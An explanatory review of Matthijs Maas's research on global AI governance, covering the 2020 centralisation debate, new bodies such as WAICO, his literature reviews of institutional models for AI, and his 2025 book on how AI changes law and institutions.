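# Matthijs Maas on advanced AI governance and international institutions

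## One world organisation for AI or many: the 2020 study and what followed

Governments handle most cross-border problems through treaties and international organisations, but some fields are much more centralised than others. The World Trade Organization (WTO) oversees most of the world's trade rules, while hundreds of separate agreements, many of them overlapping, cover the environment. Artificial intelligence has no settled arrangement of either kind, and scholars disagree about which it needs.

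Matthijs Maas, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), has worked since before 2020 on whether AI should have one world organisation or many. He holds a doctorate in law from the University of Copenhagen and wrote the book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). LawAI lists his subjects as the design of international institutions for AI, the effect of AI on international law, and law that adapts to new technology. These are all part of advanced AI governance, the study and shaping of the norms, laws and institutions that affect how people develop and use highly capable AI.

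In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, a short conference paper from February 2020, Cihon, Maas and Kemp looked to the history of other international bodies for lessons about AI. The three contributed equally and drew lots for the order of their names, so the paper's claims are not Maas's alone.

The argument uses four terms from the study of international relations. A regime is the set of principles, norms, rules and decision procedures that states and others expect one another to follow in one area of international relations. A regime complex is a group of three or more regimes that deal with the same issue, have overlapping members and interact in ways that can cause problems. Centralisation is the degree to which one umbrella institution covers the governance of an issue. Fragmentation is a patchwork of institutions on one issue that differ in scope, membership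 and often rules. It is also a matter of degree, and some will always remain without a world government.

Cihon and colleagues consider the objection that AI is a loose collection of technologies with different risks, so no single body could sensibly govern it. They find this important but not fully convincing, since "environment" and "energy" are just as hard to define and countries run ministries for both. A central body could also take on only the high-risk uses, such as autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare, or only an input such as large-scale computing power. They leave that choice open and weigh centralisation in the abstract, which makes the analysis widely applicable but also rather hard to refute.

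### Six considerations from the history of other regimes

One argument for a central body is that it can have more political power. The WTO's rules carry so much weight that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of a clash. Environmental governance has no comparable central body, and its treaties can work against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, potent greenhouse gases that worsened a problem another treaty was meant to address. States took decades to agree on a fix, the Kigali Amendment. The WTO example has held up less well, because a central institution keeps its power only while its strongest members tolerate it. In December 2019, two months before the paper appeared, the WTO's appeals body lost the quorum it needs to hear cases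 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

Efficiency and participation also favour a single organisation. Each environmental agreement has its own meetings, reporting duties and secretariat, which lawyers call "treaty congestion". Rich states have enough staff to keep up, but poorer states and civil society groups have to miss some meetings. Cihon and colleagues saw the same problem starting in AI, with parallel meetings around the world and organisations competing for scarce machine-learning experts.

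One argument against centralisation is that it is slow, and the paper supports this with figures. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree a 26% cut in tariffs under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's forerunner. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree a 38% cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. The tariff comparison slightly overstates the effect of adding parties, because the Uruguay negotiators also dealt with services and intellectual property and founded the WTO. The paper also gives a separate reason to expect slow talks on AI. Agreement on a new technology tends to be difficult when a few states have much larger stakes than the rest, or when industry knows much more than governments, and AI meets both conditions.

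A central body can also be brittle. Lobbyists need to capture only one institution, and the authors cite the accusations of undue corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. Old institutions also resist change, as the International Labour Organization found when it tried to reform its rule-making in the 1990s. If a flagship AI organisation failed in public, governments might be less willing to support better-designed successors. But a scattered system is open to capture by anyone who can afford to send people to every forum, and designers can make a central body more adaptable through sunset clauses, periodic renegotiation or modules that members add later. The authors conclude that brittleness depends far more on such details than on centralisation itself.

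The next issue is the trade-off between breadth and depth, or between how many states join and how much they commit to. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change expected the US Senate to refuse a treaty with binding targets, so they settled on a system of pledges and reviews that a president could join without Senate approval. This weakened every party's obligations, and the United States still left. A central AI body would face the same trade-off, probably a sharper one, because the states that lead in AI are also the most likely to resist global rules on it. Smaller agreements could reduce the problem. Instead of one comprehensive treaty on autonomous weapons, for example, states could negotiate separate ones on testing standards, liability and limits on use, and the major powers might then sign at least some of them.

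The authors do not take a side on forum shopping, the practice of choosing whichever institution is most likely to give the result one wants. Developed states moved intellectual property from the UN's trade and development conference to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines also left a stalled UN weapons convention and won a ban in the Ottawa Treaty. Success usually depends on power, and the United States led most of the successful cases.

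Policy coordination is just as ambiguous. A single institution can keep its own rules consistent, but separate institutions sometimes coordinate on their own. GATT and many regional and sectoral trade deals eventually merged into the WTO, though that took decades and included much inaction. Defenders of "polycentric" governance, including the political economist Elinor Ostrom, add that having many centres allows more experiments. The authors worry that AI may not allow time for decades of experiments.

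They conclude that a well-designed central regime for a coherent set of issues could do good, but that a bad design that states cannot undo may be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They also conclude that fragmentation would probably persist for now, so somebody should monitor it systematically. They propose tracking conflict (whether the rules of different bodies contradict each other), coordination (whether the bodies take steps to complement each other) and what they call catalyst (whether the system fills gaps in governance unprompted). The data would come from expert surveys, network analysis of citations between institutions, and automated comparison of their documents. Their companion article from later in 2020, *Fragmentation and the Future*, applies the same trade-offs to high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

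The framework does not specify how much weight each consideration should get, so a reader who cares most about speed will reach a different conclusion from one who cares most about power. The historical cases are illustrations, not a systematic sample. The framework works better as a checklist for judging a particular proposal than as an answer to the question in the paper's title. No proposal was developed enough in 2020 to make this worthwhile, but one is in 2026.

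### The institutions of 2026

The forecast of persistent fragmentation has held, though it was fairly safe, with no date or probability attached. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, cite a 2025 inventory of more than a hundred institutions that deal with AI. These institutions have no hierarchy, cluster in Europe, and divide the work among themselves only weakly. The weak division of work is discouraging evidence on the 2020 question about self-organisation.

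The United Nations has added two bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly set their terms in August 2025, and the Dialogue held its first session in July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, points out that these initiatives cannot produce binding law and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

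The Next Web (November 2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, reported that six countries and ten companies had signed a declaration on 9 November promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. Neither the United States nor China signed. The Paris Call has no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so although the breadth-and-depth trade-off suggests that a small group can agree on stricter terms, a small membership does not guarantee them. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera (November 2026) reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. That would be very fast by the standards of Kyoto or the Uruguay Round.

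To see how these bodies differ, Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, coded fifteen of the more prominent ones in June 2026. Their "orientation" score adds up the emphasis that a founding text puts on sovereignty, development and openness, and subtracts the emphasis on rights and safety. Their "formalisation" score counts how many of five things a body has: a published charter, its own secretariat, a budget, rules for voting and a settled list of members. Six of the fifteen show the spread:

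| Instrument or body | Who may join | Orientation (−2 to +3) | Formalisation (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | Any state | 0.0 | 3 |
| OECD AI Principles | States that pass a capability test | −1.0 | 4 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | States with shared values | −1.5 | 3 |
| Council of Europe AI Convention | States with shared values | −1.5 | 4 |
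| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 5 |

The index has three positive components and only two negative ones, so the distances between scores should carry little weight. The order of the scores is more informative. Across the fifteen cases, the bodies that select members by shared values are also the ones that stress rights and safety.

### WAICO as a test case

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in the table's first row, is the closest thing yet, at least by name, to the central body that Cihon and colleagues had in mind. China proposed it in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, described it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN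 Charter. Eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify, as EconoTimes reported in *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement in an order published on 18 November, the Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). The agreement enters into force after three ratifications, so counting China and Russia, it needed one more.

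WAICO went from proposal to signature in twelve months, which is quick compared with the Kyoto Protocol or the Uruguay Round. But its founders kept the commitments light. Magliveras goes through the agreement article by article, and the functions it sets out are mostly cooperative: matching supply and demand for AI among members, building capacity, aligning strategies and technical standards, and sharing good practice. The agreement covers only civilian AI, so it leaves out autonomous weapons and military cyber operations, where Cihon and colleagues already saw governance failing in 2020.

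Brittleness is a more serious worry. WAICO has a Secretariat and a decision-making Council of all members. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum. The Council aims for consensus and, if that fails, decides by two-thirds of those present and voting. If all 38 signatories became full members, 26 could hold a meeting and 18 could carry a vote. With only the three members needed for entry into force, two could meet and decide everything. Magliveras fears that a WAICO stuck at that size would be an international organisation in name only. WAICO's funding also raises the question of capture. It may accept contributions from companies and individuals as well as members' dues, provided that the Council approves and the contributions do not distort the organisation's purposes. How well that safeguard works will depend on the Council, which has not yet met.

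WAICO looks stronger on participation. Any state may apply, whatever its values or political system, and dues will follow a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union that can take account of a country's ability to pay. President Xi Jinping also promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, as China Economic Review reported in *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). This offer is valuable to a small government that cannot staff a dozen forums, but it does not reduce the number of forums. States that already attend the others will have one more secretariat to fund if they join.

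WAICO's designers chose breadth over depth, but its 38 signatories so far amount to only about a fifth of the UN's members. The absentees listed in *WAICO emerges* (Hárs, 2026) include the United States, every EU state, Japan, South Korea, Australia and India. Hárs, who teaches international law in Budapest, explains some of these absences. The EU has its own binding law, India is at odds with both China and Pakistan, and Washington opposes AI regulation in general. The American absence also reflects a broader retreat, which no plausible WAICO membership rule would have changed. The United Nations University (2026) noted that the United States had announced plans to leave 66 international institutions and bodies.

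Without those states, WAICO starts with little of the political power that makes centralisation attractive. Cihon and colleagues observed that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had American backing from the beginning and may simply have expressed American power. WAICO could do the same for China. Magliveras thinks that WAICO might one day issue binding principles without a further treaty, though mainly for states in Asia, Africa and Latin America. That would give it influence over a bloc, but less authority than the WTO once had over trade.

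Forum shopping explains WAICO better than the other considerations do. Cihon and colleagues describe creating a new venue as one form of it, and Hárs sees this as a habit of Chinese diplomacy. China works within existing bodies where it can gain influence, as at the WTO and the World Health Organization, but builds parallel institutions, such as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where Western states will not give up their leading positions, as at the International Monetary Fund. Guey and colleagues call this "competitive regime creation", a term from the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane. WAICO may still do some good, since many developing countries had no seat in the Western-led clubs, and the landmine campaigners showed that a new venue can achieve what an old one could not. But a world organisation that half the major AI powers stay out of adds to the fragmentation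 of AI governance.

There is almost no evidence yet on the last point, policy coordination. The agreement makes convergence with the UN's work on AI one of WAICO's functions, and Guterres attended the signing. He called WAICO a "natural development" of China's earlier AI initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), although Hárs noted that he did not endorse it. The test of coordination will come when WAICO writes a technical standard that differs from an OECD or European one.

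Other scholars have mostly concluded that AI governance will remain a patchwork and that the useful work is to improve it. Roberts, Hine, Taddeo and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, argue that rivalry between states and the weakness of existing international institutions make a strong central body unattainable. They would rather strengthen existing institutions and the coordination between them. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, also expect a regime complex rather than a single institution. Magliveras disagrees, arguing that only global regulation can work because private companies develop AI across borders, and that the UN has failed at a task that was its responsibility. Cihon and colleagues left room for both views, but they also raised the possibility that the real obstacle is geopolitical. The dispute would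 then matter less, because a central body would add a layer of complexity without resolving the conflict between the great powers.

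## The reviews of 2022 and 2023: mapping the field and its institutional options

After the 2020 work on centralisation, Maas turned to a more basic problem. Researchers studying how to govern highly capable AI disagreed about when it would arrive, how dangerous it would be and who could influence it, and they often used the same word for different things. The field was young and small, and many researchers did not know what their colleagues were working on. Maas responded with a series of posts in 2022 and four literature reviews in 2023, one co-written with José Jaime Villalobos.

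### Disagreement over assumptions and words

Maas (2022), in *Strategic perspectives on long-term AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that the field lacked "strategic clarity", an agreed account of how the things people could do now would lead to a good outcome later. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* also called this lack a key bottleneck. The survey was sent in late 2022 to 229 people who knew the field, and 107 responded.

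Maas planned to describe 15 "strategic perspectives", each a loose cluster of views about how AI will develop, what success would look like and what to do next. People with a "partisan" perspective want to pick a champion and help it build advanced AI first. Those with a "coalitional" one want a joint programme, so that nobody has to race. "Containing" means coordinating to delay advanced AI or never build it, and "adaptation-enabling" means keeping today's institutions flexible enough to govern it later. The fifteenth, "Perspective X", was a placeholder for any perspective Maas had not thought of.

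Maas tentatively thought that the field should spread its effort over several perspectives. But if advanced AI was coming very soon and there was a reasonable chance of aligning it (getting it to do what people intend), he would favour policies written explicitly for it and an all-out engineering effort on the first such system. If alignment looked very unlikely to succeed, he would favour containing advanced AI. AI has progressed much faster since 2022 than most of the field expected, so spreading effort is now harder to defend by his own criteria.

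One reader identified with ten of the perspectives and thought people should more or less pursue them all. Maas conceded that his framing suggested too strongly that people have to choose between them, but he pointed out that some conflict. For example, supporters of anticipatory policy want to talk openly to policymakers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most tasks, while supporters of some other perspectives would rather avoid the subject. The series stopped after its second post, before the detailed account of each perspective.

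In October 2023, Maas published *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a report that collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. People define AI for three different purposes, so he did not look for a single best definition. Researchers who want to build AI need a definition that marks out their field and its goals. Those who want to study its effects on society need one that also covers the people who develop and maintain it. Regulators need a workable legal target, and Maas thinks AI's capabilities or its effects on society are usually a better target than its technical design.

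A poor legal definition can ruin a law, a problem Maas calls "governance misspecification". Lawmakers often regulate a stand-in for the thing they care about, and the stand-in can fail to match it. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", which it first defined as those capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons "in orbit", but the Soviet Union developed a system that could send them through space without completing an orbit.

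In many policy settings, Maas prefers terms such as "foundation model" and "general-purpose AI system" to "AGI", because early versions of these systems exist and policymakers already use the terms. He still sees a use for the vague term "AGI", because leading companies say they are trying to build it and the public needs a word for that goal to hold them to account for it.

### The long review of November 2023

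In *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), Maas tried to map the whole field. His definition of advanced AI governance covers both existing and future AI, and it states that the work should help people decide what part such systems will play in the future and manage the change. In 2022 he had used the term "long-term AI governance" and defined it by good long-term outcomes. Under the newer definition, people can take part in the field while agreeing on less.

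The criteria for inclusion are just as broad, and a work has to meet only one of four. It can deal directly with future, potentially transformative AI. It can deal with today's AI, if at least some of its authors care what their analysis implies for later systems. Work on today's AI without that interest also counts if the field could learn from it, and so does work on other technologies. The last two criteria have almost no limit, but they bring in some of the review's most useful material. For example, Maas cites a count of 69 states that at some time seemed able to pursue nuclear weapons, of which ten built them and seven started a programme but gave it up.

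In 2022, Maas said that a clear strategy needs an account of the problem, knowledge of the options and a way to choose among them. The review has three parts, which match these needs.

Part I covers work that clarifies the problem. Maas sorts this work by "strategic parameters", the features of the world that determine what kind of challenge AI governance is. Technical parameters include how soon advanced AI might arrive, by what route, and how it could cause a catastrophe. Deployment parameters concern who is likely to build it and with what computing power, data and talent. Governance parameters include public opinion, the laws that already apply, and how AI may change the law. Part I also draws lessons from history, theory and ethics.

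Part II covers work that identifies options, and distinguishes actors, levers and pathways. Key actors are those whose decisions will strongly affect the outcome, such as AI companies, chipmakers and governments. Levers are the tools these actors can use, and pathways are the ways others can get them to use those tools well. For example, a minister is an actor, an export ban is a lever, and a briefing that persuades the minister to impose the ban is a pathway.

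Part III covers work that prescribes policy. Some entries set priorities or offer rules of thumb for drafting durable regulation, but most are concrete proposals, from lab safety practices to new treaties.

### One question through the three parts: a licence for large training runs

A government might consider requiring a licence to train models with more than a set amount of computing power. Part I would help it decide whether computing power is the right thing to control. Maas lists arguments for and against the view that existing methods will produce advanced AI if developers simply use more computing power and data. If the sceptics are right, the licence could miss the systems that matter most. He also lists work on the cost of training and on improvements in algorithms, which let developers get the same performance from less computing power. The old American export controls appear again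 as a warning about thresholds that go out of date. Other sources cover practical barriers, such as the difficulty of defining AI in law and the shortage of officials able to enforce a rule.

Part II identifies the actors whose help the government would need. Legislatures can create licensing regimes and require sellers of computing power to check who their customers are. The second rule would depend on a few companies, since Maas puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 61% of the world cloud market. The chip industry also has levers, including operating licences, inspections, records of where chips go, and limits built into the chips. The pathways for influencing these actors range from advocacy in the legislature to legal scholarship that might sway a court. Courts matter because they can review drastic government action taken in response to AI risk.

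The licence has a single entry, in Part III, which describes a process for setting safety standards, a duty on developers to register and report, and a mechanism to make them comply. Nearby entries cover alternatives, including a temporary pause on very large training runs, voluntary company policies and a worldwide cap on computing power. Maas presents all of these "without comparison or prioritization". The government would get a well-organised set of sources but no advice on whether to go ahead with the licence. It would also have to work out how the parts relate, for example that the work on algorithms in Part I could undermine the licence in Part III.

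### Limits, and what has aged

Maas set out to organise sources by topic without discussing each in detail, and he warns that including a work does not mean endorsing it. He estimates that the review captures "at best ~70%" of the work on many of its questions, and probably less, partly because much of the field's work was unpublished. This estimate is a personal guess with no method behind it. The coverage is also uneven, because researchers had written more about the problem than about concrete proposals. He expected the review to become outdated soon.

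The lists of names are now the most outdated part of the reviews. Maas counted Inflection and Adept among nine leading firms pursuing AGI, but by the middle of 2024 Inflection's founders had left for Microsoft and Adept's for Amazon. He listed the EU AI Act as a regime under development, and it is now law. President Biden's executive order on AI, which he mentions several times, was revoked in January 2025. The review's figures for the graphics processor market were misleading even in 2023. They give Intel 62% and Nvidia 20%, which describes ordinary personal computers. Nvidia already dominated the market for the chips that train large models, which are the ones a licensing authority would care about.

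The distinction between actors, levers and pathways has lasted much better than the review's lists, because it does not depend on who is in them. The historical cases are also still as useful. A reader in 2026 can still use the review to check whether a plan has missed a step, but will need other sources for the current state of almost everything it names.

### Seven models for an international institution

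The review of international institutions has a narrower subject and has kept more of its value. According to Guey and colleagues, the decisive questions by 2026 were which institutions states join and why, whereas earlier debates were about which principles states endorse.

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) begins by outlining five approaches to global AI governance. States can regulate at home and rely on the effects abroad, apply existing international law to AI, adapt existing institutions, create new institutions modelled on earlier ones, or invent a wholly new kind. The review deals mainly with the fourth approach, though Maas and Villalobos warn that it is not necessarily the easiest, since states have increasingly preferred to extend existing institutions. They then sort 49 proposals into seven models by function.

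| Model | Function | Existing example | A proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Establish the facts, without recommending policy | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | A similar panel to track and forecast progress in AI |
| Political consensus and norms | Help states agree on a response and set informal rules | G7 | A forum in a neutral country that starts with non-binding rules |
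| Policy coordination | Align national rules and standards | International Civil Aviation Organization | A body that certifies each country's oversight of AI |
| Enforcement | Prevent the production, spread or irresponsible use of a dangerous technology | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | An agency that approves training runs above a certain size |
| Emergency response | Give early warning and protect stability | Financial Stability Board | A Geotechnology Stability Board |
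| Joint research | Pool research towards a common goal | CERN, the European physics laboratory | A single secure facility for the most advanced AI |
| Distribution of benefits | Give access to those who lack it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | A public-private partnership that buys or builds AI for underserved countries |

The main objection to a scientific panel is that it would come too early. Almost two decades of international assessments preceded the IPCC, and scientists agree much less about the risks of AI than about the climate. AI companies also control much of the data a panel would need. Maas and Villalobos add that without decisive evidence, a panel might even deepen the disagreement. The UN's new scientific panel will test these objections.

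A political forum faces the trade-off between breadth and depth described in the 2020 paper. With a wide membership, it may agree slowly and on very little, but without China it could produce a split regime. Non-binding agreements may also have little force.

Under the certification proposal in the third row, each country would set up its own AI regulator, and the international body would certify the country instead of inspecting its companies, which would help to protect trade secrets. The proposal has an unusual way of dealing with states that refuse to take part: members would put up trade barriers against uncertified countries and against goods made with those countries' AI. Critics of this model doubt that an international body could update its standards fast enough, attract enough states or settle which AI systems to cover. The trade barriers address the doubt about attracting states,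 provided that the large markets join. Maas and Villalobos cite somewhat encouraging research, which found that American and Chinese technical experts readily work together on technical standards. Their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical standards.

Enforcement attracts the most proposals, many of them for an "IAEA for AI". The one in the table comes from the campaign group PauseAI and amounts to an international version of the training licence. Much of the criticism is about whether AI is similar enough to nuclear technology, and some critics fear that central control would entrench the companies that already lead. The IAEA's history suggests a more practical objection, which is that an AI agency would be of little use if it took forty years to acquire its powers. The IAEA began work in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took on its leading role with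 the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and gained stronger powers of verification only in 1997.

Emergency response has received much less attention. The proposed Geotechnology Stability Board would coordinate national regulators, stop companies from hiding in lenient jurisdictions and block uploads of highly dangerous open models. Maas and Villalobos found few critiques of such bodies but added their own, that an international response may come too late once a dangerous system is in use.

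The joint research proposal in the table is the most drastic of the seven. Only its facility would be allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and a global moratorium would bar everyone else from developing AI above a set level of computing power. Even a modest joint project could draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them and leak the models it studies. Other critics reject the comparison with the Manhattan Project because that project had a single goal, whereas researchers disagree about what AI safety means.

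A body that distributes benefits might spread dangerous capabilities along with useful ones. It might achieve little in countries that lack the infrastructure and training to use what it provides. Maas and Villalobos also expect complaints about participation, because earlier initiatives invited poorer countries to take part without giving them the resources to do so properly.

The seven models are best understood as functions that one organisation can combine. The IAEA appears under coordination, enforcement, emergency response and distribution. WAICO combines coordination and distribution, since it is meant to align standards and build capacity. It has no enforcement role, so the objections to an "IAEA for AI" mostly do not apply to it, but the doubts about attracting the states that matter apply fully.

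Maas and Villalobos conclude that most of the proposals are vague and leave out the specific features an institution would need to work. They did not always assess how effective the models were, and they list doing so first among the directions for further research. The review is therefore more useful for learning what people had suggested by 2023 than for judging which suggestions deserved support.

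### Four models or seven, and later use

Two months earlier, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) had started instead from what the world might need. The eleven authors, who included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, named eight functions, from supporting safety research to controlling inputs such as chips, and judged how far each would serve four objectives. Monitoring compliance and controlling inputs each got a plain "yes" for only one objective, managing geopolitical risk. They then grouped the functions into four institutions.

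The first, a Commission on Frontier AI, matches the scientific model. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance, so Maas and Villalobos classify it under both coordination and enforcement. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to AI and is the partnership in the last row of the table. An AI Safety Project would conduct joint research. Ho and colleagues propose no separate body for emergencies or for purely political agreement, so the seven-model scheme is more complete.

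The shorter scheme is better argued, because its authors give a reason for each function and say when it would be worth having. For example, they distinguish degrees of monitoring, from self-reporting by states to inspections of large data centres, and expect agreement to get harder as monitoring gets more intrusive. They also criticise their own ideas. They think a Commission might fail to build consensus because there is too little research to assess, and note that a recent IPCC report drew on 14,000 papers. Maas and Villalobos take many of their critiques from this paper, including some for four of the seven models, so there was evidently little outside criticism of the proposals in 2023.

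Later scholars have used the seven models mainly as a reference. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cites them alongside the four models of Ho and colleagues as examples of work on what institutions ought to exist. He puts the number of proposals at 47, the figure in an early summary of the review. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Maas and Villalobos as the literature review on new international AI institutions.

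The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has made the most practical use of the 2023 review in *Global Governance of AI*, its online map of international efforts. The map's seven "building blocks" draw on the review and two other comparative studies. Villalobos now leads the institute's multilateral work, so this use of the review is not independent. The blocks also differ from the review's seven models. For example, "red lines" and "compliance mechanisms" are separate blocks, while all institutions share one. The map dates from before the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue began work, and it described none of the proposed institutions as existing yet, with those two as possible exceptions. It listed no existing initiatives for emergency response or compliance mechanisms.

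## The 2025 book: how AI changes society, law and institutions

The literature reviews organised other people's ideas, while Maas set out his own in his doctoral dissertation and the book that grew out of it. He submitted the dissertation to the University of Copenhagen's law faculty in September 2020, seven months after the paper on centralisation appeared, and presented it in April 2021. He shared it online about two years after submitting it, in *‘Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change’ (PhD dissertation)*. He described its subject as how to govern "a changing technology, in a changing world" with systems of governance that may change too. He thought most of the analysis had held up and asked readers to tell him what had not, since he was about to rewrite it.

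The rewriting took longer than he planned. He had a contract by August 2022 and was due to deliver the book in 2023, according to *Oxford University Press to Publish ‘Architectures of Artificial Intelligence Governance’* (2022), a notice from the Cambridge research centre CSER. *Architectures of Global AI Governance* came out in autumn 2025 at 656 pages, with a free digital edition. It covers everyday civilian AI, military AI and advanced AI, three areas studied mostly by separate groups of experts. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore counts this breadth among the book's strengths. In *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), he points out that the boundaries blurred further soon after publication, when Anthropic and the US Department of Defense clashed in public over the military use of Claude, a general-purpose model. Anthropic did not want it used for lethal decisions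 or mass domestic surveillance.

In the abstract on LawAI's *OUP Book* page, Maas argues that people can choose how to govern AI, and he objects to the common picture of it as a wave that nobody can control. He says the institutions they choose must cope with three kinds of change, and he takes a concept from earlier scholarship for each. He uses sociotechnical change for how AI's uses and effects on society keep changing, governance disruption for how AI alters international law, and regime complexity for the shifting politics among the institutions that govern AI.

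### What to regulate, and when

A sociotechnical change is a change in what people do or how they relate to one another that a technology makes possible. Maas wants regulators to organise their work around such changes and focus less on the technology itself. *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Rayón-Viña, 2026) describes the four layers that connect the technology to these changes. Computational techniques give a system capabilities, people use those capabilities in applications, and the applications have impacts on behaviour, social relations and power.

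In face recognition, image-processing algorithms are the technique, and matching a face to a name is the capability. If a police force connects the software to street cameras, that is an application, and if people then stay away from protests, that is an impact. Banning one algorithm would do little for the protesters, because the police could buy software that uses another. In an earlier chapter, *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021), Maas contrasted his approach with regulating one application at a time and with asking only how AI affects an existing field of law. He wanted to supplement both, not replace them.

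Only some changes call for new rules. Maas lists six kinds of problem that can justify intervention: ethical challenges, security threats, risks to physical safety, structural changes, common benefits and governance disruption. A hiring program that rejects qualified women is an ethical challenge, a terrorist who plans an attack with AI is a security threat, and a self-driving car that hits a cyclist is a safety risk. If AI tips the military balance between two rivals, the problem is structural. Such a problem can arise without anyone misusing AI, so a court may have no one to hold liable. Common benefits are gains that states could miss by failing to cooperate, such as cheap medical diagnosis for poor countries. Governance disruption is on the list because damage to the law also has to be fixed.

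Rayón-Viña, a researcher at the University of Oviedo, finds this the most interesting part of the framework. A regulator can ask which kind of problem a case presents and choose a legal tool to suit it, instead of starting from another list of ethical principles. Chesterman is less convinced that all of it needs new law. He thinks existing human rights law and product liability can handle bias and safety if governments make sure they apply to AI. In his view, the law's real gaps are rules against AI that people could not control or contain, and rules that keep an AI system's actions traceable to a person, company or state.

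Maas also considers when to regulate, drawing on a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. Rules are easy to impose early in a technology's life, when nobody knows which ones it needs, but much harder to introduce later, when the risks are clearer. Chesterman gives examples of acting too early and too late. The United States fell behind in stem-cell research after a moratorium in 2001, and governments left social media alone for two decades.

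The US export controls on supercomputers, which Maas had used as a warning in his 2023 reviews, show how often an early rule can need updating. Maas traces their history in a footnote that he mentions in *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, a self-interview from December 2025. Six revisions raised the threshold from 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) in 1991 to 85,000 by 2001, a 436-fold increase, which means it doubled about every 14 months on average.

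Officials could at least change the number quickly. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) raised the limit for one group of countries from 10,000 to 20,000 MTOPS, and the new limit took effect the day it was published. A treaty would be much harder to update. If states had written the 1991 threshold into a treaty that entered into force only in 1999, the threshold would have started at about a hundredth of the new American limit. An AI treaty that includes a computing threshold needs a way to change it without requiring every member to ratify the treaty again.

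### How AI changes the law

Maas discusses the supercomputer thresholds in his chapter on governance disruption. He uses this term for the ways AI changes the content of law, the processes that make and apply it, and its political foundations. He sorts these effects into development, displacement and destruction.

Development happens when a new technology exposes a gap in the law and lawmakers or courts patch it. Chesterman's example is maritime law, which long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel and so did not properly cover ships without crews. Amending the definition solves the problem. He approves of Maas's restraint on this point, since AI mostly speeds up or transforms activities that already fall under some country's jurisdiction, whereas space travel opened up new territory.

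Patches are still easy to get wrong because, as Rayón-Viña describes, it is difficult to write rules that are general enough to outlast a technology and precise enough for people to apply consistently. In the United States, the supercomputer thresholds were so specific that they kept going out of date, while the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984 was so broad that, as Chesterman recalls, a literal reading threatened people with jail for sharing a password with their spouse.

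Displacement means AI takes over work that people now do within the legal system, or makes some of it unnecessary. Maas (2021) gives three routes in *AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law*. AI could help write rules and settle disputes. It could monitor states and help enforce their obligations. States could also replace some law with technical designs that control behaviour directly, much as a speed limiter in a car does the job of a speed limit. The book surveys monitoring in arms control, human rights and environmental law. An arms control agency might, for instance, use software to search satellite images for undeclared sites.

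Asked in the self-interview whether to automate international law, Maas answers that only the entirely uncontested parts would be suitable, and then takes away some of those. One obstacle is that a state which reveals enough to prove its compliance may also reveal military secrets. Another is data poisoning, in which someone feeds a system false data so that it reaches the wrong result. Both obstacles are worst in arms control, where reliable monitoring would be most valuable. (Maas later worked on a different use of AI in international law, agents that follow treaties themselves.)

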